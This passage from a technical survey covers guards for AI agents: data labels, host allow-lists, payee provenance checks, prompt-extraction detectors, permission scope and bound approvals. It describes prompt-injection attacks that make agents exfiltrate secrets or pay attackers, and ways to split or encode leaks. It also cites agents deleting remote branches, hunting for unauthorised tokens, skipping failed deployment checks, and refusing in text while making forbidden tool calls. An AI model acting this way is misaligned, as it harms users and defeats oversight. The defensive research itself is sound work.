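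How finely to divide an agent's context is also unsettled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open challenge and suggests that dividing it by message or by role (user, system and tool) would be practical.

Even perfect data labels would miss some leaks, because an agent's choice of action can reveal private information. If an agent posts a routine public notice only when a confidential merger is going ahead, the notice reveals the merger without containing any of the confidential text. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent such leaks. Preventing them would essentially require banning every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

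### Checking the destination

A rule about who may read data needs a list of people, but a tool call usually names a channel, an account or a host, so the guard has to look up who is behind it. In Microsoft's example policy for a tool that posts to a Teams channel, the policy engine fetches the channel's member list just before the call runs and crosses off everyone who may already read the message. If anyone is left, the engine asks the user whether to proceed and identifies the people who would gain access.

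Operators can't look up who can read data sent to an arbitrary web host, so they often use an allow-list of approved hosts instead. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared an allow-list with several other defences. They asked an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to summarize a web page containing a planted instruction to send secret data from the agent's context to an outside host. They ran this test 30 times for each defence.

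| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of hosts | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The agent tried to send the data in every test, and the allow-list guard always refused because the host wasn't on the list. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose a host that no reasonable list would include. They warn that attackers can also use a listed site that has been compromised or that forwards requests elsewhere. They tested the defences only on malicious pages, so the results don't measure how often an allow-list would block legitimate requests.

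The two content filters are harder to judge. They inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model, when monitored, reformatted the data or avoided the strings the filters look for, but they don't explain how it could have detected a filter. These results are therefore weak evidence that the filters work.

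An allow-list is most useful when the acceptable destinations are few and stable. A person's email contacts and payees are numerous and change over time, so a guard might instead use a known-contact check, which tests whether the recipient is in the user's address book or past transactions. A related check uses provenance, the record of where an argument's value came from. *SPA* (2026) describes systems whose policies can require a tool argument to originate from a trusted source. Such a policy would accept a payee's account number from the bank's own records but reject one from a stranger's email.

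### Where the payee came from

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two AgentDojo banking runs that make the same three calls in the same order.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns a supplier's invoice | Returns an email with a planted instruction to pay |
| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments, including some with the supplier | Returns the same history |
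| `send_money` | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account mentioned only in the email |

The tools and action classes are identical, so a guard has to go back through the trace and find out whether the payee's account number had appeared in the account records. The replay study's rule is

$$\square\, \forall p.\,(\mathit{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \mathit{known\_payee}(p))$$

The rule flags a run if the agent transfers money to a payee $p$ who was not already known from earlier in the run. A payee becomes known when its account number appears in a structured sender or recipient field, such as those in a list of past transactions. An account number that appears only in the text of an email doesn't make the payee known.

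A second rule does the same for email in the workspace environment, flagging a message if no earlier tool result listed the recipient in a field such as participant, owner or sender. This is a broad definition of a contact, since it includes anyone who has written to the user.

Kekatos and colleagues compared each rule with the matching action-class rule on GPT-4o's recorded runs. Each row here covers a single rule, while the earlier banking figures of 97.4% and 79.2% came from all five class rules together.

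| Environment | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.80 |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |
| Workspace | Any export | 42.5% | 15.2% | 2.79 |
| Workspace | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% | 3.61 |

Checking the payee removed almost half of the false alarms in banking but also reduced detection. Some of the lost detections may not have been real, because the class rule's flag on a payment that the user requested can count as a detection. The remaining false alarms are unsurprising, since people pay new suppliers and write to new contacts. A flag from either rule is still weak evidence of harm when harm is rare.

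The attack figures come from 576 successful attacks in banking and 518 in the workspace, but the benign figures come from only 25 banking runs and 46 workspace runs. The fall from 44.0% to 24.0% in banking is a change from 11 runs to 6, and the workspace improvement is a change from 7 to 5. The 95% confidence intervals for the two banking rates, 26.7% to 62.9% and 11.5% to 43.4%, overlap widely.

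To get a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled the benign runs of every model in AgentDojo's published records, 700 from banking and 1,376 from the workspace. The payee rule cleared 75 banking runs that the class rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 such workspace runs. Neither rule flagged any run that the class rule had passed. An exact McNemar test, which compares two methods on the same cases, gives $p = 5.3 \times 10^{-23}$ for banking and $p = 1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ for the workspace.

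Those p-values are weaker evidence than they look. The provenance rules add a condition to the class rules, so a run could lose a flag but not gain one. A rule that dropped flags at random would also pass this test. The pooled runs also aren't independent, because many models performed the same tasks. In the pooled data, the benefit does extend beyond GPT-4o, but it is smaller. The payee rule cleared 10.7% of the pooled banking runs, compared with 20% of GPT-4o's.

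The evidence that provenance improves discrimination is therefore the rise in the likelihood ratio, which is encouraging but imprecise because the benign samples are small. This evidence also depends on the assumption that the attacker can't make an account number look like part of the user's records, which "When the metadata is false" examines.

### Comparing the call with a policy

Once the guard has labels for the data and a list of recipients, it needs a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones. The first allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows a call to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. This second policy limits what a message can disclose, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, since a planted instruction could still cause the agent to send a misleading message.

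Operators can require both a trusted context and a recipient on the data's list of readers, or accept either one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) accepts either for tools that send data, so users can share their own files with new people if the request is made in a trusted context. However, the agent's own mistakes also pass if it has read nothing untrusted. Requiring both conditions would catch those mistakes but would also stop users from sharing information with anyone new.

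Costa and colleagues tested their policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, an ordinary agent carried out 152 genuine attacks. With policies, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted a few attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none broke the policies. In some cases the guard had blocked the call, and in others the policies allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link.

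These results show how well the policies work when the labels are right. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and a wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

The policies also made the agents less useful. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

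| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss for every type of task except travel. The travel policies allow most tools to run after the agent has read untrusted data, so the ordinary agent lost nothing there. GPT-4o, however, often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

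Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much the policies limit agents. The guard can ask a person to approve a blocked call instead of letting it fail, and many deployed agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. On AgentDojo, a basic form of information-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. An agent with access to the labels and policies while it plans reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

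Users need to give fewer approvals partly because they can approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. But a mistaken approval then covers everything in the email, and the experiment assumed that people would approve correctly. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for confidentiality. They argue that whether someone should share private data depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would disclose it.

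In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code checks each call before it runs. The language model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open, but it can't waive the check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticizes a different design, in which a language model enforces the policies and can be persuaded to ignore them.

### Why the risk belongs to the session

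In Willison's lethal trifecta, an attacker plants an instruction in untrusted content, has the agent read private data, and collects the data through an outside channel. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration in which the planted text was in a calendar event, which the agent could read through one server, and a separate tool could run code. Since users often combine tools from several servers, no server's developer can assess the risk alone.

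Microsoft's prototype for GitHub uses labels to detect when an agent's context combines untrusted and private data. For example, a stranger might open an issue in a public repository asking the agent to post information from a private repository as a comment. Reading the issue labels the agent's context untrusted, and reading the private repository also labels it private. The policy then stops the agent from posting anything publicly. If the agent works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, its context never has both labels, so it can finish without interruption.

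A simpler guard tracks whether the agent has read anything private and whether it has read anything untrusted during the session, without labeling individual pieces of data. Once both are true, it blocks any call that could send data out, or asks the user first. Someone only has to mark which tools read private data, read untrusted data, or can send data out. But once an agent has read one private file and one web page, it can't send even an unrelated message without approval.

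Data can leak without the full trifecta, because the agent can make a mistake without any untrusted content. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private access key, which the agent exposes when it pushes the project with Git. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Both the copy and the push do what the user asked, and the Git command doesn't mention the key. A guard would have no reason to stop the push unless it carried the file's label forward from the copy. A policy that accepts any call made in a trusted context would allow the push, because no outsider's text was involved.

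Adam and colleagues recorded this scenario and two others, each in a harmless and a harmful version, then replayed them with four kinds of protection. A fixed sandbox around the tools allowed the push in both versions. Their prototype, which combines analysis of each tool's code with limits set for each call, allowed the harmless push and blocked the harmful one. It could block the harmful push by cutting off the network for that call, or by hiding the configuration file so that the rest of the project was still published. It was the only protection that handled all six cases correctly. But a policy source built for the experiment had already indicated whether the file was sensitive, so the test doesn't show that a guard could have discovered this itself.

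A guard also has to look at the agent's calls, because its visible reply may show nothing wrong. Lan and colleagues ran their attack 480 times, varying where the instruction appeared on the page and how the data was sent. The agent sent out data in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the reply to the user looked harmless, so a classifier that read only the final replies would have had almost nothing to detect. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's host. The 88.1% shouldn't be taken as a typical rate, since the experiment used one small model, put the secret directly in its context and gave it only a minimal system prompt.

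In half of the runs, the planted instruction told the agent to send the secret in several pieces. This made the attack less reliable, but it also made single requests less revealing. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognizable secret data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The reported share for the first three requests is even lower, at 15.8%, which can't be right because the first three include the first, so these figures need some caution. Lan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, tracking where data came from instead of what it looks like, because a four-character fragment of an access key would still carry the label of its source.

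## Detecting prompt extraction

The guards in the previous section label private data when a tool returns it, but a system prompt is already in the agent's context when the run starts. The agent is supposed to follow that prompt at every step. The context also holds the tool definitions, the conversation history and any memory (notes saved from earlier sessions).

Developers hide the system prompt, and often the tool definitions, from the user because these may contain business rules or security policies that would help an attacker. Memory and conversation history usually belong to the user, so an agent can repeat them to that user but shouldn't send them to anyone else.

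An agent can leak hidden text in its visible reply or in the arguments of a tool call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's context can leak through tool arguments. Most defences don't cover these arguments. They act on individual requests, the model's output or the hidden prompt itself, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

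### Classifying the request

A request classifier reads the user's message before the model does and estimates the chance that it is an extraction attempt. The classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary requests.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested three open-source tools that contain such classifiers or similar checks. The test used 11,000 extraction requests and 1,000 ordinary ones. The target was a document assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old model, and the study kept only attacks that worked on that assistant.

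| Tool | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 7.9 |
| Rebuff, with repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% | 29 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% | No exact value |

Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 benign requests, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The other figures are probably optimistic too, because Gakh and Bahsi chose some of the score thresholds on the data used to measure performance, and all the attacks drew on the same five techniques.

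Request classifiers can do much worse on less familiar attacks. An attack called LeakAgent trains a language model to write extraction requests. When Nayan and colleagues mixed these requests with ordinary ones, LLM Guard caught only about 71% of the extraction requests, and a classifier called PromptGuard 2 caught about 35%.

An attacker can also spread an extraction over many messages. A question about an assistant's guidelines is ordinary, and so is a request for more precise wording, but a long series of such questions may recover the whole prompt. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, therefore compares each request with earlier ones in the session:

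1. A classifier scores the request by itself and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard converts the request into a numerical representation of its meaning and links it to the most similar earlier request, provided the two are similar enough.
3. It adds up the similarities within each linked group, and a statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups, since someone revising an essay also sends many similar requests.

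The last two steps apply only to groups of at least 30 requests, so the guard depends on the single-request classifier for a shorter series.

AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of attack requests across four attack methods and five collections of benign requests, and it flagged at most 3.4% of the benign ones. Nayan and colleagues also tested it against two attacks that adapt to the model's answers. An exact copy of the prompt leaked in at most 1% of cases, and a copy inside a longer answer in at most 9%. But AdvGuard monitors only the user's messages, and its designers exclude attacks that arrive solely through documents or tools, which is a serious gap for an agent that reads web pages and email.

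Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, get their signal from the model that receives the request. Their detector, LeakGauge, appends a fixed sentence to the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". The model doesn't write anything at this stage. LeakGauge only reads the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the added sentence. For an input $x$ and a sentence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, it records

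$$\ell_t = \log P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

for every $t$. Extraction requests and ordinary requests produce different patterns in these numbers, and a very small neural network turns the pattern into a risk score.

Zhang and colleagues compared LeakGauge with other detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They set each detector to flag 5% of benign requests and tested it on a collection of attacks not used to train or configure it. They also tested the two text classifiers as their developers released them.

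| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, as released | Request text | 33.3% | 5 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, retrained | Request text | 85.4% | 5 ms |
| PIGuard, as released | Request text | 66.7% | 1 ms |
| PIGuard, retrained | Request text | 87.2% | 1 ms |
| Attention-Tracker | The model's attention values | 93.1% | 46 ms |
| I'vDtL | The model's hidden states | 94.7% | 71 ms |
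| LeakGauge | Token probabilities | 96.3% | 10 ms |

If one request in a thousand were an attack, only about 2% of the requests that LeakGauge flagged at this setting would be attacks.

Across 11 models, LeakGauge detected system prompt extraction with a ROC-AUC of 0.944 to 0.991 when neither the attack nor the prompt had appeared in training. The benign requests in that test came from Natural Questions, a collection of search questions. Customers asking a shop's assistant about its rules would probably be harder to distinguish from attackers.

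### Measuring overlap with the protected text

An output check compares what the agent is about to send with the hidden text. A simple version counts shared sequences of $n$ words. If $G_n(p)$ is the set of such sequences in the protected text $p$, and $G_n(y)$ is the set in the output $y$, then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_n(p, y) = \frac{|G_n(p) \cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(p)|}$$

Suppose a shop's system prompt is "Never offer refunds above 50 dollars without manager approval." Its nine words form seven three-word sequences, so with $n = 3$ the scores are:

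| Output | Shared sequences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "My rule is: never offer refunds above 50 dollars without manager approval." | 7 | 1.00 |
| "Sorry, I can't offer refunds above 50 dollars." | 3 | 0.43 |
| "A manager must agree to any refund over $50." | 0 | 0 |
| The rule translated into French | 0 | 0 |
| The rule with its words in reverse order | 0 | 0 |

The last three outputs reveal the whole rule but score zero, while an ordinary answer to a customer scores 0.43. No threshold can flag the three leaks without also flagging the ordinary answer. Counting single words would catch the reversed version, but it would also raise the ordinary answer's score to 0.56. An output encoded by replacing every letter would still score zero.

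Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a filter of this type, which blocks a reply if it contains the whole prompt or shares with it a run of words longer than a set limit. They tried three attacks on five models with three collections of prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the reply was very close in meaning to the prompt. Without a defence, success rates ranged from 29% to 99%. With the filter, the rate was below 5% in 40 of the 45 combinations, although it reached 32% in one. The other five all involved the same collection of short role descriptions, where a slightly altered copy may not share a long enough run of words to be blocked. Das and colleagues designed their attacks to obtain an exact copy, which is the easiest kind of leak for an overlap filter to catch.

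Filters based on embedding similarity compare meaning instead of wording, which helps them catch paraphrases. But Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that a translated prompt can evade such a filter if the embedding model was trained mainly on English.

Their own detector, PromptKeeper, doesn't compare the texts directly. It calculates the average log-probability of the reply's tokens,

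$$M(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid p, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ the user's request and $m$ the number of tokens. It then checks whether this value is more typical of replies written with the system prompt or without it. If the evidence points to a leak, the model writes a new reply using a generic dummy prompt.

On Llama 3.1 8B, replies to extraction requests scored an average of 56.3 out of 100 for how closely their wording matched the hidden prompts. A filter based on similarity of meaning reduced this to 25.7, and PromptKeeper reduced it to 13.2. The score was 12.6 when the model had no system prompt, so PromptKeeper removed almost all of the measurable leak. However, PromptKeeper requires token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

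Replacing a reply is also safer than refusing to answer. If a guard refuses only when a reply matches the prompt, an attacker can guess at a hidden value and learn from the refusals which guesses were close.

A language-model judge, like the content classifier in the previous section, can also look for paraphrases. *PrivDrift* (2026) tests whether models repeat secrets from earlier in a conversation. It counts a leak if either a text match or a language-model judge finds one.

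### Planting marker strings

Developers can make copying easier to detect by putting a random string, often called a canary, in the hidden prompt. The string has no other use, so its appearance in an output is strong evidence of a leak. A guard only has to search for an exact match.

The search is slightly harder when the model sends its reply in pieces, because a marker may be split across two of them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) solves this by searching each piece together with the one before it. The pieces can be as long as the longest marker, so a split marker still appears whole in one of the searches.

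Markers work only if the model copies them with the rest of the prompt. In tests by Gakh and Bahsi, the default marker checks in Vigil and Rebuff caught between 0% and 1% of successful extractions, depending on the type of attack. GPT-3.5 disclosed its instructions but left out the marker, probably because the marker didn't look like part of them. After Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the prompt explaining that the marker was a secret to include only when someone asked for the instructions, Rebuff's detection rate rose to between 41% and 94%. A translated prompt may still contain the marker, but an encoding that changes every character prevents a match.

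### What tool metadata adds

A guard can search a call's arguments for markers and overlap with the prompt, just as it searches a reply. It can also use the call's metadata to detect that text is in the wrong place, even if it can't read the text.

A label that marks the system prompt as confidential can't be used on its own to decide which outputs to block. The prompt is meant to influence every output, so under the join rule from the previous section, every output would inherit the label, and the guard would have to block even a simple answer to a customer. Jiang and colleagues similarly observe that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. The label can still identify which text the overlap and marker checks should look for. Ordinary label tracking may also work for memory, if the agent loads it only when a task needs it.

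The tool's schema is more informative. For example, a shop's support agent might make two calls, each with 400 words of text in one argument. The text is encoded, so it has no overlap with the hidden prompt.

| | `create_ticket` | `track_parcel` |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | `description` | `parcel_number` |
| What the tool needs | An account of the customer's problem | A 12-character code |
| Destination | The company's ticket system | An outside courier |
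| Is 400 words normal? | Yes | No |

A guard can block the parcel call without interpreting the text, because a 400-word argument is too long to be a parcel number. Paraphrasing or translating the prompt wouldn't help the attacker, because the guard is checking length and format. If the schema defines the argument only as a string, the operator can set a length limit based on past calls.

The ticket call is harder to judge because tickets normally have long descriptions. The destination appears safe because the company owns the ticket system, but a customer may be able to read the ticket. The guard has to check who can read the destination as well as who owns it, and it still needs a text check to tell a complaint from a copied prompt. Encoded text might look odd in a ticket, but a good paraphrase would not.

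An attacker could also evade a length limit by dividing the prompt among many short arguments. If a malicious tool is described as needing the whole conversation, a long argument will seem normal ("When the metadata is false").

None of these detector studies measured how much tool metadata improves detection, because they worked with requests, replies and signals from the model. The benefit in the parcel example is therefore plausible, but no detection rate supports it. A suitable experiment would run one guard on the same calls with and without the schema, data label and destination, and include many tools that normally take long text.

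### Why replies are different

Metadata helps less when the agent discloses its prompt in an ordinary reply, because there is no tool call to describe.

| | Visible reply | Tool-call argument |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Always the user | Depends on the tool and its arguments |
| Expected content | Almost any text | What the schema asks for |
| Useful metadata | Mostly the session's history | Tool, schema, destination and data label |
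| Text checks | Overlap, markers and a language-model judge | The same, applied to every argument |

An honest answer and a leaked prompt both go to the same user as free text. A guard that looked only at the recipient and format would flag them equally often, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Session history can add information, and Nayan and colleagues use the order of requests and the session they belong to, but AdvGuard still has to compare what the requests mean.

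However, checking the reply doesn't protect the tool call's arguments. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in text while making the forbidden tool call. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). All the models did much better when their prompts reinforced safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts the safety of its tool calls. Neither experiment tested prompt extraction.

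*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found a similar gap for private data such as medical records. When several agents cooperated, the final reply leaked such data in 27.2% of runs. Including messages between agents and shared memory raised the share of runs with a leak to 68.9%, so checking only the replies would have missed leaks in 41.7% of runs. The benchmark treats tool arguments as a separate channel, but the large-scale measurements don't cover that channel, and the protected data didn't include system prompts.

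## Using permission scope and approvals to detect safety bypass

Data labels and recipient checks may miss a safety bypass that involves no private data and no outside destination, such as an agent deleting a colleague's files or turning off a server's logging. To detect a bypass, a guard needs information about what the user authorized for the current task and which checks or approvals must come before the call.

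### What the agent can do and what the user allowed

Agents usually have far more access than a single task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub with a classic access token that has the "repo" scope. The token gives the agent access to roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and covers every repository the user can access. If the user asks the agent to correct a spelling mistake in one file, the agent could also edit files in an unrelated repository.

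Permission scope is a narrower set, the operations and resources that the user authorized for this task. It can be written as a set $S$ of pairs, each joining one operation to one resource. For the spelling correction, it might be

$$S = \{(\text{read}, \text{website repository}),\ (\text{edit}, \text{README file})\}$$

If $E(c)$ is the set of effects of a call $c$, written as the same kind of pairs, the call is within scope when

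$$E(c) \subseteq S$$

The guard allows an edit to the README but rejects a script that edits the README and then changes who can access the repository, because the access change is outside the permitted set. The guard therefore has to determine what a call will do, which may require more than the tool's name. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

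Researchers disagree about how narrowly to define the set of permitted actions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action outside the minimal set needed for the request as privilege escalation. An unnecessary calendar lookup would qualify, though few users would object to it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the "effective mandate", which is whatever a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. This standard is closer to what people mean by permission, but applying it requires understanding the request.

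### Three forms of safety bypass

| Form | Example | Fields that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding scope | Deleting shared branches when the user may have meant local ones | Operation, resource, owner of the resource, scope of the task |
| Disabling a protection | Turning off a server's logging | The setting that the call changes, its new value |
| Skipping a required check or approval | Deploying software without verification | Skip options, result of the last check, approval record |

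In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. In another, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A token found this way might work, but the user had not authorized the agent to use it.

The guard needs a list of the settings that count as safeguards so that it can recognize when a call disables one. It has to check which setting a call to a tool named `update_config` changes, because the name alone makes the call look routine. Anthropic's default rules block an agent from disabling logging and from changing its own permission settings. The second rule protects the scope test, because an agent that can edit its own scope can make any call pass.

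Anthropic also gives an example of a skipped check. A deployment command failed a pre-check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification. With invented field names, a guard's record of the two calls might look like this:

| Field | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `deploy` | `deploy` |
| Target | Shared servers | Shared servers |
| Skip verification | No | Yes |
| Last check on this version | None | Failed |

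A rule based only on the tool, target and action class would treat the calls alike, but a rule about order can tell them apart:

$$\square\, \forall v.\,(\mathit{deploy}(v) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \mathit{passed}(v))$$

A deployment of version $v$ must follow a passed check on that same version, so a successful check on older code doesn't count. The rule can only work before deployment if the check runs as a separate step whose result the guard can read. A simpler rule would flag any call with the skip option set. It needs no check results, but it would also flag calls where the user knows the check is broken and has asked the agent to skip it. Auto mode blocks the retry because it could affect shared infrastructure.

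### What an approval covers

If the user has approved a call that would otherwise break a rule, the guard needs a record of exactly what the user approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, model approvals on European payment regulation, under which the authentication code for a remote payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw when authorizing it. An approval for an agent's action can likewise be a record bound to an action, an object, an amount and a time.

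Suppose a user approves an 80-dollar payment to a plumber, and the agent later proposes a different payment:

| Field | Approval | Proposed call |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send a payment | Send a payment |
| Object | The plumber's account | Another account |
| Amount | 80 dollars | 800 dollars |
| Time | Before 15:00, once only | 14:20 |

If the guard had recorded only that the user approved "payments", it would accept the new call. Comparing every field shows that the payee and the amount are wrong. The once-only condition also stops the agent from paying the plumber twice.

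Kodathala and colleagues bind the approval to a digest, a short code computed from the full details of the call, so any change to the call produces a mismatch. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later runs the saved copy, so the agent cannot alter the arguments while the user is deciding.

If each approval covered only one exact call, the user would have to approve every call. Kodathala and colleagues therefore let a user approve a fixed number of calls before a set time, with chosen fields free to vary within a limit. For example, the user could allow three payments of up to 500 dollars each to the same supplier before Friday. The payee still has to match exactly.

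Consent given in conversation is harder to match to a specific action. Auto mode's classifier let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistook something in the session for consent to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's history. Structured approvals leave less room for this error. Kodathala and colleagues tested them in 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairs of AgentDojo attacks. Binding each approval to the exact call stopped an agent from changing the call afterwards, reusing the approval or exceeding its limits, while approvals without that binding allowed all three every time. The approvers were simulated or were language models, so the tests don't show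 how well people would judge the requests.

An approval also proves only that someone agreed to the action. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well have been harmless, but Anthropic says people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

### SEAgent's labels and policies

SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, is a mandatory access control framework, which means that central rules decide what each agent may do and the agent can't override them. It gives every tool five labels:

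| Label | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the tool acts on | Local, external, physical |
| Action | The type of operation | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity | How serious the effect could be | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Whether the result may contain personal data | General, personal |
| Integrity | Whether the result may contain harmful content | Trusted, unfiltered |

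For example, a tool that turns on a camera is labeled "physical", "execute" and "high-sensitivity". Its result is labeled "general" and "trusted" because it only reports that the camera is on.

SEAgent also builds a graph of how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases during a run. Each policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along that path, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Before a call runs, SEAgent checks the policies from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the call goes ahead.

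Ji and colleagues tested four policies. One denies a write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity if it follows unfiltered information from an external tool. Another stops an agent from sending email after it reads highly sensitive personal data. The other two restrict what can happen after the agent uses an unverified database or when an unverified agent is involved.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. False alarms were measured on different tasks, from the API-Bank benchmark. SEAgent raised none on tasks that needed one or two tools and flagged only two of those that needed three or more (5.1%). In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labeled unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment.

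Since the attacks and the harmless tasks came from different benchmarks, the two results can't be combined into a meaningful likelihood ratio. The false-alarm rate might be much higher on AgentDojo, where many ordinary tasks require the agent to read someone else's text and act on it. Costa and colleagues' policies, which similarly restrict actions after untrusted input, roughly halved the share of workspace tasks that an ordinary agent completed.

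The results also depend on accurate labels. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label 80 tools and measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 1.00 for object but 0.77 for sensitivity, the one label that all four policies use. For instance, the model rated a web navigation tool's sensitivity as low, while people rated it as moderate. A mistake like that can exempt a tool from a policy, so people corrected the labels before the main tests.

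SEAgent's policies check for dangerous flows of information but don't compare calls with the user's request. The system is designed on the assumption that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. If no untrusted content had entered the run, none of the four policies would match the retried deployment, and SEAgent would allow it. An operator could add a policy for the skip flag, since SEAgent's rules can also check a call's arguments.

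### Deriving the scope from the request

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, uses a language model to write down the scope before the agent reads anything that an attacker could control. The model, GPT-5.2, receives the user's request, the agent's system message and the list of available tools. It returns an intent graph, which is a plan with three kinds of limits:

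- Each step lists the tools that it may use.
- A step can restrict an argument if the request determines its value, such as a named recipient.
- Links between steps require one to come before another.

Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, which takes a median of 5.7 microseconds. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the people invited to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to send an email. When the agent tries to follow it, the audit blocks the call because the plan doesn't include `send_email`.

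A strict plan also blocks harmless lookups that the model did not anticipate. Shavit therefore sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand and let 44 of them skip the audit because they only read the user's own data. Web page fetches were still audited because a web address can be used to send data out.

Calls that the audit flags can go to a second stage, where a reasoning model checks whether each one is a necessary step toward the user's goal. This model receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag. It doesn't receive tool results, so planted text can reach it only if the agent has copied the text into a call. If the model fails or returns an unreadable answer, the flag stays.

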